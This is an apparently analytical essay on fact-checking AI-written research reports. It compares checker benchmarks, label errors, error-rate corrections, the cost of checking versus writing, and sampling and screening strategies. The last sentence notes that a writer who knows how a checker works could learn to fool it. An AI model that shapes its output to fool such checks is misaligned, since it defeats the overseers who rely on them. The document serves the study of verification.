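Huang and colleagues compared checkers on 621 sentences from deep research reports, using labels that experts had revised after reading AI agents' arguments. Every checker ran on GPT-4.1 except in the last row. The last two columns are calculated from the published precision and recall, which imply that about 381 of the sentences were supported.

| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims rejected | Unsupported claims accepted |
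|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 63% | 23% |
| FactCheck-GPT | 55.0% | 49% | 39% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 59% | 20% |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 42% | 41% |
| SmolAgents | 68.8% | – | – |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 1% | 78% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 12% | 23% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 8% | 20% |

(SmolAgents' published precision and recall don't fit its accuracy, so its last two cells are blank.)

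The four older systems, SAFE, VeriScore, FactCheck-GPT and FIRE, all scored below the roughly 61% that a checker would get by accepting every sentence without reading it. They judge each claim from short search extracts, so they often reject claims whose evidence is spread across a whole paper. This fits the low scores of SAFE and VeriScore well, but FactCheck-GPT and FIRE also accepted about 40% of the unsupported claims, so they must have other problems too.

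GPT-Researcher, a general research agent adapted for checking, has the opposite fault: it reads more widely, but it counts a source as support just for being on the right topic. It accepted 99% of the supported claims and 78% of the unsupported ones, which makes it only slightly more useful than accepting everything. Letting it search more deeply lowered its accuracy to 68.3%. DeepFact-Eval reduces this problem by asking detailed questions about each document.

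The benchmark probably overstates DeepFact-Eval's accuracy somewhat. In two of the three rounds in which experts revised the labels, DeepFact-Eval itself generated the arguments for changing them. None of the four older systems was used this way. DeepFact-Eval is still likely to be more accurate than they are, because its 25-point lead over the best of them is hard to explain by biased labels alone.

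### When the label is wrong

Benchmarks count a disagreement with the label as an error by the checker, even if the label is wrong. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for wrong labels among 1,749 claims from 14 datasets, 11 of which are in LLM-AggreFact. They ran four language models on every claim and had three judge models review the reasoning wherever a verdict differed from the label. People then examined the 344 claims where the reasoning passed. They found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of all the claims) and 159 ambiguous claims (9.1%). The model was clearly wrong on the other 68.

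In one ambiguous case, the source and the claim used different nicknames for Manchester United. A model that links both nicknames to the club will accept such a claim, but an annotator unfamiliar with football may reject it.

After Seo and colleagues corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous claims, all nine checkers they compared scored 8 to 13 points higher. That increase is larger than the difference between GPT-4 and the current leaders on LLM-AggreFact. MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth. Seo and colleagues warn against applying their 16% figure to the full datasets, because they had filtered and rebalanced the claims first and did not check every label by hand.

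Results on ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialists' questions, suggest that faulty labels can also keep checkers' scores from rising. In 2024 the best checker in *AttributionBench* scored 62% on it. The leading systems of November 2026 score about 60% on the version in LLM-AggreFact, although they run on far better models. In Seo and colleagues' sample from ExpertQA, correcting labels and removing examples cut the number of claims labeled unsupported from 50 to 29.

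Such labels can also affect the order of the leaderboard. GauntletScore ranks first only because it beats nimble-v4-max by about nine points on AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries. Without that set, nimble-v4-max would lead by 80.6% to 79.8%. AggreFact-CNN has only 57 unsupported claims in the test, and in Seo and colleagues' sample from it, the number of unsupported claims fell from 47 to 21.

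Experts sometimes disagree about the right label even with detailed instructions. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked fact-checking specialists whether claims in AI answers about the news were true. Their agreement was 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, compared with 0.83 for specialists sorting cited sources by type. Many disputes were about how strictly to read a claim. For example, experts could reasonably differ on how much evidence "most" requires in the claim that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council lacks legitimacy.

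The AI judge in that study had a macro-F1 of 0.69 and rejected too many claims. Senior fact-checkers then re-examined more than 200 claims that the judge had rejected and the specialists had accepted, and found that in 60% of cases the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous. For example, one answer stated that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

The judge was right about some of these claims, but fewer than the 60% suggests. The specialists were told to mark ambiguous claims as true, so by that standard the judge was wrong to reject them. Wilde and colleagues don't report how many of the 60% were ambiguous and how many were clearly false.

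Agreement can be much higher on a narrower task. For the Chinese legal citations in *LegalCiteTrust*, Li and colleagues report a kappa of 0.82 between their judge model and an expert. Their labels are precisely defined, and the figure includes the easy question of whether the cited authority exists.

Re-examining only the cases where the checker and the label disagree also tends to favour the checker, because errors they share go unnoticed, as they did in the experts' audits. When Huang and colleagues did this for DeepFact-Eval on SciFact, its estimated accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7%. The true accuracy is probably between the two figures.

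### How many accepted claims are wrong?

Finding the errors a checker missed requires reviewing the claims it accepted. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) reports such a review for a system that answers questions about heart disease. GPT-5.4 wrote each answer from memory, and GPT-4.1-mini then checked every claim against passages from European treatment guidelines.

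A practising internist reviewed 100 of the accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts. A second judge model had disputed 11 of 300 claims, and the internist's sample included all 11.

| Accepted claims | Reviewed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The second judge agreed | 89 | 2 (2.2%) |
| The second judge disagreed | 11 | 3 (27.3%) |

When the two groups are weighted by their true sizes, an estimated 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). All five errors were small. For example, two answers gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. The comparison between the groups is based on very few errors, but if the second judge's disagreement were unrelated to whether a claim was wrong, a split this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time.

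Masimov and colleagues project that about 452 of the 14,274 accepted claims were wrong. This error rate, 3.2%, is low partly because most of the claims were correct to begin with. The checker caught 284 wrong claims, so on these figures it missed about 61% of the errors. The confidence interval for that share is wide, from 25% to 77%, but even the low end is well above 3.2%.

The flags were unreliable too. Of the 606 claims that the checker rejected, 284 contradicted the guidelines and 235 were consistent with them. The other 87 were correct according to another source or matched a different version of the guideline. Masimov and colleagues count only the 284, or 47% of the flags, as real errors. Under the definition of support used here, the 87 were also unsupported, which would make 61% of the flags correct.

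### Models checking their own claims

A language model can often recognise its own mistakes when asked to check them separately. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked current models whether research questions had already been studied. The models cited related papers and often said that one nearly answered the question. Zyskind then took the question behind a published paper and either changed two of its main parts, such as the method and the outcome, or moved it to a distant field, so that the paper no longer nearly answered it. The models still tended to cite the original paper as a near match.

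GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet made 138 wrong claims of this kind. When Zyskind had them check the cited papers in a separate step, with the full text where available, they rejected 120 of the 138, a miss rate of 13%. They also accepted 230 of 245 correct claims about questions with only one part changed, a false-alarm rate of 6%. On questions from newly accepted conference papers, they rejected 31 of 34 wrong claims.

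These rates are better than those of the leading systems on LLM-AggreFact, but the task is easier in some ways, because the model compares one paper with one question and usually has the whole paper. Of the 138 wrong claims, 109 were about the paper that Zyskind had used to build the question, so they are less varied than the errors in an ordinary report. The result still shows that a model can write an overstatement that it can detect.

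### What these rates mean for a 200-claim report

Suppose a report makes 200 cited claims and 30 of them (15%) are unsupported, close to the rate analysts found in DealsFlow's reports. Suppose also that the checker misses 20% of unsupported claims and rejects 20% of supported ones, roughly the error rates of the frontier model in GauntletScore.

- The checker catches 24 of the 30 unsupported claims and misses 6.
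- It also rejects 34 of the 170 supported claims.
- It therefore raises 58 flags, and 24 of them (41%) are real.
- It accepts 142 claims, and 6 of them (4%) are unsupported.

More than half of the flags are false, even though the checker is right on 80% of supported claims and 80% of unsupported ones. Supported claims outnumber unsupported ones by almost six to one, so the 20% of supported claims it wrongly flags outnumber the 80% of unsupported claims it correctly flags.

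The table repeats the calculation with other assumptions. The last three rows use rates close to those of one of GauntletScore's cheaper models, of DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5, and of the self-checks.

| Unsupported claims, out of 200 | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Flags | Real flags | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 20% | 46 | 8 (17%) | 2 |
| 30 | 20% | 20% | 58 | 24 (41%) | 6 |
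| 80 | 20% | 20% | 88 | 64 (73%) | 16 |
| 30 | 33% | 11% | 39 | 20 (51%) | 10 |
| 30 | 20% | 8% | 38 | 24 (63%) | 6 |
| 30 | 13% | 6% | 36 | 26 (72%) | 4 |

The first three rows use the same checker. As reports improve, a larger share of its flags are false, and a reviewer who finds that 38 of 46 flagged claims are supported may start to ignore the checker. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps most with this problem. Cutting it from 20% (second row) to 8% (fifth row) removes 20 false flags without causing the checker to miss more errors.

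### Correcting a measured error rate

The checker in the first example flags 58 of 200 claims, so a study that took its verdicts at face value would report that 29% of the claims were unsupported, almost twice the true rate.

If the checker's error rates are known, the true rate can be recovered. Let *u* be the true share of unsupported claims, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The measured share of flagged claims, *r*, is then

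*r* = *u*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *u*)*f*,

and solving for *u* gives

*u* = (*r* − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*).

In the example, this gives (0.29 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20 − 0.20) = 0.15, the true rate. Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests.

The estimated true rate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate, *f*. With the same 29%, the true rate would be about 22% if *f* were 15%, and about 7% if *f* were 25%. An analyst who took a slightly wrong false-alarm rate from a benchmark could therefore get an estimate that is off by a factor of two or more.

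Onweller and colleagues found that 41% of GPT-5.2's citations failed their factual test. The later benchmark uses the same evaluation method, so its error rates for the judge models in the earlier table are a natural choice for correcting this figure, but the result varies widely by model. The true failure rate would be about 33% with GPT-5.4-mini's error rates and about 13% with Claude Opus 4.6's. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rates give a negative number, which is impossible.

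An impossible result means that the borrowed rates don't apply to the new material. The checkers tested by Goo and colleagues are another example. On SciFact, four of the five rejected at least half of the supported claims. At those rates, each would have flagged at least half of the citations in the AI systems' answers, but none flagged more than about 18%. The claims in SciFact are probably much harder to judge than those in the answers.

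A safer method is to have people label a random sample of the flagged claims and another of the accepted ones, from the same reports. The true rate of unsupported claims is then the share of claims flagged times the fraction of those that are actually unsupported, plus the share accepted times the fraction of those that are unsupported. In the example, that is 0.29 × 0.41 + 0.71 × 0.04, or about 15% again.

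This calculation can be done with real data from Masimov and colleagues, whose checker flagged 4.1% of the claims. Adding the 284 errors it caught to the estimated 452 it missed gives a true error rate of about 4.9%, with a range of 2.5% to 8.4%. The two rates were close only because the number of false flags nearly offset the number of missed errors. More than half of the flags were false, and the checker missed more than half of the errors.

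## Does checking cost more than writing, and does the gap grow?

Checking a cited report costs more than writing it when people do the checking, and usually when a search agent does. An automated check that only compares each claim with its cited source can cost about as much as writing the report, or less. Whether the gap grows depends on what changes. Checking a report twice as long takes about twice as much work, and a hard claim can cost a thousand times as much to check as an easy one. As AI prices fall, the gap widens mainly where people still do the checking.

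### How cost grows with length

Suppose a report makes *n* claims, each claim cites *s* sources, and each source is *L* tokens long. If a model charges a price *p* per token, and the checker reads every cited source in full for every claim, the cost is

*C* = *n* × *s* × *L* × *p*.

If a document makes 200 claims and cites two sources for each, and each source is 10,000 tokens long (about 7,500 words), the checker reads 4 million tokens. At $2 per million, OpenAI's price for GPT-4.1 in December 2025, the reading costs $8, plus a little for writing the verdicts. A person who reads 250 words a minute would need half an hour per source and 200 hours in all.

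The work of checking grows linearly with the number of claims, and much of it is rereading the same sources. If the 400 citations lead to only 80 sources, a checker that reads each source once and checks all the relevant claims against it needs 800,000 tokens, or $1.60, while the person working the same way needs 40 hours.

Checking citations one at a time can't reveal that a report contradicts itself. One section might date the lorry ban on Ellwick Bridge to June 2021, citing the county, and another might date it to July, citing a newspaper. Both citations could pass. To be sure of finding every such conflict, a reviewer would have to compare every pair of claims, and *n* claims form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs.

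| Claims | Citations, at two per claim | Pairs of claims |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 4,950 |
| 200 | 400 | 19,900 |
| 400 | 800 | 79,800 |

Doubling the number of claims in a report roughly quadruples the number of pairs to compare. If a model needs about 200 tokens to judge a pair, comparing all the pairs in a 200-claim report costs about $8, the same as checking its citations. At 400 claims, comparing the pairs costs twice as much as checking the citations. Most pairs are about unrelated things, and a model can read the whole report at once for a few cents, but it may not compare any two sentences that conflict.

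There is no such formula for claims that something doesn't exist. The cost of checking "No other bridge in the county has a lorry ban" depends on how many bridges the county has and how well it documents them, and the report contains neither fact. Without a complete list of bans, a reviewer can search council minutes and old newspapers until the budget runs out and still not prove the claim. DeepFact-Eval's limit of 40 sources caps the cost but can leave the claim unresolved.

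### Checking only part of a long report

Reviewers often check only a few of the claims in a long document. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka, 2026) models a reviewer who can check only a fixed number of claims and decides from those whether the whole document is fit to publish. As the document grows, passing the check becomes weaker evidence that the document is sound.

For example, suppose a report contains three unsupported claims and a reviewer checks 20 claims at random. The reviewer misses all three about 51% of the time if the report has 100 claims, 73% if it has 200, and 86% if it has 400. Keeping the figure at 51% would take about 40 checks for the 200-claim report and 80 for the 400-claim report, so the number of checks needed again grows in proportion to the report's length.

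Bańka tested the model on two collections of claims labelled against Wikipedia. If the number of unsupported claims stayed fixed, adding supported ones could make a document more likely to pass and the pass less informative. The effect is strongest when errors are rare. If 15% of a report's claims were unsupported, checking 20 claims at random would find at least one unsupported claim 96% of the time, however long the report was.

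All these figures are for a single reviewer. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that an author structures an argument once, while every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. If fifty people rely on a report and each spends an hour checking it, they spend fifty hours in total, much of it on the same few claims.

### Why silence is expensive to check

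A reviewer may need only one passage to confirm that a source supports a claim, but may have to read the whole source to show that it doesn't, because supporting text could be on any page.

Suppose each claim cites one source with 20 passages, and a reviewer reads them in order, stopping at the one that supports the claim. If that passage is equally likely to be any of the 20, the reviewer reads 10.5 passages on average for a supported claim and all 20 for an unsupported one. In a report with 170 supported and 30 unsupported claims, the unsupported ones make up 15% of the claims but account for about 25% of the passages read.

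A good search tool increases the imbalance. If it always puts the supporting passage among the first two results, the reviewer reads at most two passages for each supported claim, or 340 in all. The 30 unsupported claims still require reading 600, now 64% of the total.

A contradicted claim can take little reading to check, because one passage may refute it. If a document claims that a bridge closed to all traffic, the sentence "Cars may still cross" in the cited county notice is enough to show that the claim is wrong. Checking takes more reading when the source doesn't address the claim at all. If the document also mentions a £4 million repair bill, the checker has to read the whole notice to establish that the bill isn't there. Confirming that a source supports a claim can also take more than one passage, since a later page may contain an exception.

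Having a model read a source's full text costs the same whether or not the source supports the claim. If the model reads only selected passages to save money, rejecting a claim is again harder than confirming it, because a rejection assumes that the search would have found any supporting evidence.

In tests by *Peerify*, selecting passages reduced the reading from about 21,000 tokens per claim to about 2,200, with no loss of accuracy on the sets of claims whose evidence was in the manuscript. On one set, the score for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 0.866 to 0.904, perhaps because there was less irrelevant text to distract it. But a manuscript is a single document on a single topic, and a missing passage is harder to notice in a report that cites hundreds of pages.

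### From a fraction of a cent to several hours

The cheapest check is whether a cited work exists. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that check reference entries, reports that a rule-based lookup costs a fraction of a cent per entry. A single call to a language model costs cents, and an agent that uses tools costs two to five times more, without a proportional gain in accuracy.

The system in *Understanding before verifying* (2026) compares a claim with the cited article at an estimated cost of $0.011 per citation, or $110 for 10,000. Finding the relevant evidence accounts for about $0.010 of that, mainly because the model has to process the article's full text.

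Checking costs much more when the checker has to find its own evidence. Huang and colleagues report the cost per claim for each of their search agents, using GPT-4.1 at December 2025 prices. The last column shows the cost for 200 claims.

| Checker | Accuracy | Cost per claim | Cost for 200 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | $0.18 | $36 |
| GPT-Researcher, searching more deeply | 68.3% | $0.28 | $56 |
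| SmolAgents | 68.8% | $0.62 | $124 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | $0.21 | $42 |
| DeepFact-Eval, five claims at a time | 77.9% | $0.30 | $60 |
| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | 83.4% | $1.16 | $232 |

DeepFact-Eval uses about 517,000 input tokens per claim when it checks claims one at a time, about as many as reading the 10,000-token source in the earlier example 50 times. Spending more doesn't always help, as the second and third rows show, and how the agent uses the money matters at least as much as the amount.

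Human checking varies even more. Online workers in the Google DeepMind study by Jain and colleagues made 25.2 ratings an hour, or about one every two and a half minutes. Huang and colleagues' specialists were far slower: their benchmark took over 400 expert-hours for 944 claims, an average of at least 25 minutes each. In a pilot, a single difficult claim could take hours because its evidence was scattered across technical papers.

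That 25 minutes covers the first judgment and three later rounds in which specialists reviewed an AI agent's objections. The first round took 65.5% of the specialists' time on the test claims. If the same share applies to the whole benchmark, a first judgment took about 17 minutes. By the same calculation, reviewing a claim took about 9 minutes in the second round and 5 in each of the last two. The specialists already knew the claims by then, so someone new to a claim would probably need longer to review an agent's objection to it.

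### A bill for 200 claims

The price of writing a report is harder to establish than the price of checking one. Many people pay a flat subscription, so they never see a charge for each report. Developers who pay by use get bills that vary with how much the agent reads. *Idea2Prior* (2026) checked official prices in October 2026 and found that Google gives only estimated ranges for its deep research agents, and that the two OpenAI models on the list had a shutdown date of 23 July.

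One developer's bill gives a rough idea of what it costs to generate a report. In *Google Gemini Deep Research Costs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the developer reported paying around $200 a day for about 80 reports. That is about $2.50 each, which the developer rounded up to "almost $3". The developer used the December 2025 version of the agent, so the figure is from about the same time as DeepFact-Eval's costs. Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent* guide now uses an April 2026 version in its examples.

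The table compares that $2.50 with the cost of checking 200 claims in several ways. The costs are based on one citation per claim and $30 an hour for all human time, the average rate Huang and colleagues paid their specialists.

| Method | Time | Cost | Multiple of writing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model compares each claim with the cited article | – | $2.20 | 0.9 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | – | $42 | 17 |
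| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | – | $232 | 93 |
| One pass by an online worker | 8 hours | $240 | 95 |
| One pass by specialists | 56 hours | $1,670 | 670 |
| Specialists, with three rounds of review | 85 hours | $2,540 | 1,000 |

These methods check different things. The model in the first row tests whether the cited article supports the claim. DeepFact-Eval and the specialists tested claims against the wider literature, and the online workers searched the web to see whether sentences were true. A worker who only had to open a cited page might check more than 25 claims an hour. But a single worker's rating isn't very reliable. The more accurate majority votes in Jain and colleagues' study used about 5.5 ratings per sentence. With that many ratings, 200 claims would take 44 hours instead of eight.

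The writing cost could also be much higher than $2.50. In *Deep-research-max-preview-04-2026 consuming millions more tokens than it should?*, Nicholas_Borg, a developer on the same forum, described one report that used 23 million tokens, 22 million of them input. The account showed charges of about $133, some of which may have come from other work. If the report cost that much, DeepFact-Eval's $232 would be less than twice the cost of writing. This is an extreme case, and the developer thought the bill might be an error, but it shows how much the ratio depends on the writer.

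### A measured ratio for false articles

*VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026; a different team from DeepFact's) measured both costs on the same texts. Seven language models wrote false or misleading news-style articles, and a fact-checking agent with web access checked them. Overall, checking cost about 12 times as much as writing (18 cents against 1.5 cents), and the ratio ranged from about 3 to 169 depending on which model wrote the article.

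The ratios vary widely mostly because the cost of writing an article varied more than thirtyfold between writers, while the average cost of checking one stayed between about 15 and 22 cents. The ratio of 169 is for the cheapest writer, whose articles cost about a tenth of a cent each. The same relatively expensive agent checked every article. A cheaper one would have lowered all the ratios but might have been less accurate.

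About two-thirds of the checking cost was for web searches, which Huang, Wu and colleagues priced at 2.5 cents each. The rest was for the model's reading and reasoning, and was estimated from the length of its transcripts. That part alone was over four times the cost of writing.

I would not expect these ratios to carry over to cited reports. The articles were short and cheap to write, whereas a deep research agent's writing cost includes its own searches and reading. The checker can also use a report's citations to skip most of the searching. Finally, the articles were false by design, and some contained the expensive kind of claim described above, which the checking agent couldn't settle without an expert or non-public data. Most claims in a decent report have support, often on the cited page.

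As a rough limit, a checker that reads each cited source once reads no more sources than the writer did, because the writer had to read them too (unless it invented them). Checking a deep research report's citations by machine should therefore cost less than the research, provided the checker doesn't reread every source for every claim. This limit doesn't apply to checking the claims against everything else that has been published.

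### What happens as AI gets cheaper

Suppose model prices fall to a tenth of their present level and human wages stay the same.

| | At the prices above | After a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a report | $2.50 | $0.25 |
| Checking with DeepFact-Eval | $232 (93 times) | $23.20 (93 times) |
| Checking by specialists, with review | $2,540 (about 1,000 times) | $2,540 (about 10,000 times) |

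If a model does both the writing and the checking, a tenfold drop in the price per token leaves the ratio of checking cost to writing cost at 93, while the difference shrinks from about $230 to $23. The specialists' bill doesn't change, so the ratio of their bill to the cost of writing grows tenfold. If people respond to the lower price by ordering ten times as many reports, checking them all by hand would take 850 hours instead of 85.

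(Search fees complicate this a little. If model prices fell tenfold but searches still cost 2.5 cents, the overall ratio in *VEX-Bench* would rise from 12 to about 83. A deep research agent pays for searches when it writes as well, so its ratio would change less.)

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy on the difference between these two costs. Their cost of automating a task is

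*H* / (*K* × (*A* + *P*)),

where *H* is the task's complexity, *K* is computing power, *A* is public knowledge and *P* is private data. Their cost of verifying the result is

*w* × *t* / *S*,

where *w* is the reviewer's wage, *t* is how long it takes for the truth to come out, and *S* is the reviewer's experience. If computing power grows tenfold and nothing else changes, automation becomes ten times cheaper, while verification costs what it did before. More work then falls into a zone where machines can do it cheaply but people can't afford to check it. Catalini and colleagues call the difference between the two shares of work the measurability gap, and they expect it to widen.

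They also give reasons why verification could become more expensive. An experienced reviewer is faster, but if doubling a reviewer's experience more than doubles the wage, each check costs more. Experts may also become scarcer, because beginners learn by doing the routine work that AI is taking over. As evidence, they cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI.

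This is a model, and it includes no measurements of how much work checking takes. It also applies to some parts of a report much better than others. For a citation, *t* is the few minutes it takes to open and read the page. For a forecast of Japan's market for elderly consumers in 2036, *t* is ten years, because the checker has to wait for the outcome.

Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, reach a similar conclusion about AI systems that search for new knowledge by generating candidates, such as proofs or molecules, and testing them. With a budget *B*, a generating cost *g* and an average checking cost *v*, a system that checks everything can handle

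*N* = *B* / (*g* + *v*)

candidates, rounded down. If *v* is much larger than *g*, the cost of generating hardly matters.

By the same arithmetic, a firm with $10,000 can write and check 42 reports if each costs $2.50 to write and $232 to check. Making writing free would raise that to 43, while halving the cost of checking would raise it to 84.

NOVA's model also allows the work of checking a candidate to grow faster than the candidate's length, in proportion to length raised to some power of at least 1. A power of 2 would match comparing every pair of claims. Avestimehr and colleagues don't estimate the power from data, so the model doesn't show that this faster growth happens.

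They give a second reason to expect checking costs to rise. As a system uses up the easy discoveries, new valid candidates become rarer, and the checker has to become stricter to keep invalid candidates from outnumbering valid ones among those it accepts. Suppose 10% of candidates are new and valid, the rest are invalid, and the checker accepts every valid one. To keep invalid candidates below a tenth of everything it accepts, the checker can accept at most 1.2% of the invalid ones. If only 1% of candidates are new and valid, that limit falls to 0.11%.

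With cited reports, checking could instead get easier as writers improve, because better writers make fewer unsupported claims. To keep unsupported claims below 1% of those accepted, a checker that accepts every supported claim can miss at most 6% of the unsupported ones when they make up 15% of all claims, and 19% when they make up 5%. Better reports also require less reading. In the earlier example with a good search tool, reducing the unsupported claims from 30 to 10 cuts the reading from 940 passages to 580. These benefits depend on writers improving, but Onweller and colleagues found that support fell as agents did more research.

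### Can automated checking keep up?

The argument for a permanently widening gap depends on the assumption that people have to do the checking. Catalini and colleagues partly build this assumption into their definitions. When a verification task becomes measurable, as when a programmer replaces an inspection with an automatic test, they reclassify it as execution, whose cost falls with computing power. Verification then includes only what no machine can yet measure, so its cost unsurprisingly doesn't fall in the same way.

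Models can already do much of citation checking. For about a cent, a model can check whether a county notice gives the date of a lorry ban. Catalini and colleagues object that using AI to verify AI produces false confidence, because the writer and the checker may have the same blind spots. That risk is real, but it doesn't make checking useless, since the models in Zyskind's study caught most of their own wrong claims in a separate checking step.

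Reading each source once for many claims would save more money, but it may make the checker less accurate. When DeepFact-Eval checked ten related claims together, its cost fell by a factor of about 5.5, and its accuracy fell from 83.4% to 76.3%. Checking several claims against one cited page should be easier than checking them through one shared literature search, so an ordinary citation check might lose less accuracy.

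For a 200-claim report, checking claims one at a time costs $190 more than checking them in batches of ten and gets about 14 more verdicts right. Each extra correct verdict costs about $13, roughly what a specialist earns in the 25 minutes that Huang and colleagues' experts spent on a claim. A tenfold fall in model prices would cut that to $1.30, but lower prices alone wouldn't fix the 33 or so verdicts that DeepFact-Eval would still get wrong. Finding those would take a better checker or more of the specialists' time.

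## How can checking be made cheaper without missing more errors?

A reviewer can save effort by checking fewer claims, sharing work between claims, or getting the writer to make each claim quicker to check. Checking fewer claims works well only if the reviewer picks the right ones. Sharing work saved a lot of money in the one test that measured it, but nearly doubled the share of errors missed. Making claims quicker to check is the most promising approach because, in theory, it reduces both the effort and the number of missed errors.

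### What a random sample can show

Suppose 5% of a document's claims are unsupported. Each randomly chosen claim then has a 95% chance of being fine, and the chance that *n* claims are all fine is 0.95ⁿ. For 59 claims this is 4.8%, so 59 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If *q* is the share of unsupported claims, the number of checks needed is

*n* = ln 20 / −ln(1 − *q*),

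or roughly 3/*q*. This assumes a very long document. In a report of 200 claims with ten unsupported, 51 checks are enough, because every check also shrinks the pool in which the errors can hide.

If a reviewer checks *n* randomly chosen claims and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. That limit is about 14% after 20 checks, 3% after 100 and 1% after 300. A reviewer who finds no errors in 59 random checks of a 200-claim report still can't rule out eight unsupported claims with 95% confidence.

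These figures hold only if the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. A reviewer who misses a quarter of them, as the unaided law students did, needs 79 checks instead of 59. One who misses 47%, the upper estimate for the doctoral students, needs 112.

Bańka calculates how much a reader should trust a document after a reviewer checks a sample of its claims and finds no errors. Suppose half of all documents are sound, meaning they have no unsupported claims, and the rest have two each. If the reviewer checks five claims and finds no errors, the chance that the document is sound rises from 50% to 82% when it has ten claims, but only to 53% when it has eighty. To reach 80%, the reviewer has to check five of the ten claims or forty of the eighty.

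The target depends on how much harm a mistake does. If accepting a bad document causes a loss *L* and accepting a good one brings a gain *V*, Bańka's rule is to accept a document only when the chance that it is sound is at least *L*/(*V* + *L*). An 80% target therefore suits someone who loses four times as much from a bad document as they gain from a good one.

### Choosing which claims to check

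Suppose a haulage firm reads a 200-claim report to find out whether its lorries can use Ellwick Bridge. A random sample of 59 claims has only a 30% chance of including the one about lorries. The sample can show that the report is reliable on average, but the firm's decision depends on that claim, so the firm should first check it against the county's notice.

The value of checking a claim depends on the stakes and on whether the result could change what the firm does. If the firm relies on a claim that has a probability *w* of being wrong, its expected loss is *w* × *L*, where *L* is the loss from relying on a wrong claim. If it ignores the claim, its expected loss is (1 − *w*) × *V*, where *V* is the value of a true claim. Without a check, the firm would choose the option with the smaller expected loss, so a check can save at most that amount.

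Checking a claim is most valuable at *w* = 50% when *L* and *V* are equal, and at *w* = 10% when the loss from a false claim is nine times the value of a true one. A claim that is almost certainly wrong needs no check, because the firm can ignore it.

*Which reported inputs govern molecular docking reproducibility?* (2026) proposes a score for deciding which published simulations of molecules to run again. The score provisionally gives 45% of its weight to impact, 30% to uncertainty and 25% to risk, then adjusts for relevance, feasibility and cost. Its suggested measure of uncertainty, *p*(1 − *p*), is always highest when a claim is as likely to be wrong as right, so it would rank a claim with a 10% chance of being wrong too low when an error would have serious consequences. For citations, disagreement between judge models or low confidence from an AI checker can serve as the measure of uncertainty.

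Huang and colleagues chose sentences for their specialists based on how important and how doubtful each one was. They rated importance from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (essential to the main conclusion). In their example, 40% of the sample comes from level 5, 35% from level 4, and none from level 1. Within each level, they were more likely to choose sentences that an automated checker had rejected.

A sample like this overrepresents doubtful claims, so its error rate is a poor estimate of the whole report's. A reviewer who wants to catch errors in the critical claims and also estimate the overall error rate can divide the checks between the two goals. Suppose 20 of the report's 200 claims are critical, an error in one of them does ten times as much harm as an error elsewhere, and 5% of each kind are wrong. The table compares two ways to allocate 60 checks.

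| Design | Share of the expected harm found |
|---|---|
| 60 claims at random | 30% |
| All 20 critical claims, and 40 of the others at random | 63% |

If the 40 random checks in the second design find nothing, they still limit the error rate among the ordinary claims to about 7%.

### Cheap screening, then close inspection

An automated checker can estimate doubt for every claim, leaving people to inspect the ones it flags. You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, works out how much a first stage like this can help. A system screens *K* items cheaply and inspects *B* of them closely. Let *p* be the share of items worth inspecting, and let *J* be the information, in bits, that the screening gives about whether an item is one of them. Among the items inspected, the share that turn out to be worth it is at most

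*p* + √(ln 2 × *J* × *K* / 2*B*).

Random inspection achieves *p*, and screening can add at most the second term. Because of the square root, a reviewer with a fixed number of inspections has to screen four times as many items to double that term.

In a citation check, the items worth inspecting are the unsupported claims. In the earlier example, 30 of a report's 200 claims are unsupported, and the checker is wrong on 20% of both supported and unsupported claims. Its flags provide about 0.15 bits of information per claim. For 20 inspections, the formula's upper limit on the success rate is 86%. The actual rate is 41%, the share of flags that are correct, so a person would find about eight errors, compared with three by inspecting claims at random.

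The checker falls well short of the limit partly because its yes-or-no flags don't show which are the strongest. A score would help, especially if its highest values stood far above the rest. If scores follow a bell curve, the top tenth average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, the top hundredth 2.67 and the top thousandth 3.37, so each tenfold increase in screening adds less than the one before. *You* shows that the benefit of screening more items holds up much better when a few scores are extreme. A reviewer with little time may therefore get more from a checker that can occasionally identify an error with near certainty (for example, when the cited page is a list of swimming-pool hours) than from one that is slightly better on average.

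Inspecting all 58 flags in the example would find 24 errors, while random checking would need about 160 inspections to find as many. But nobody would look at the six errors that the checker accepted. You's theory also assumes that writers don't try to fool the checker, and a writer who knows how it works could learn to do so.

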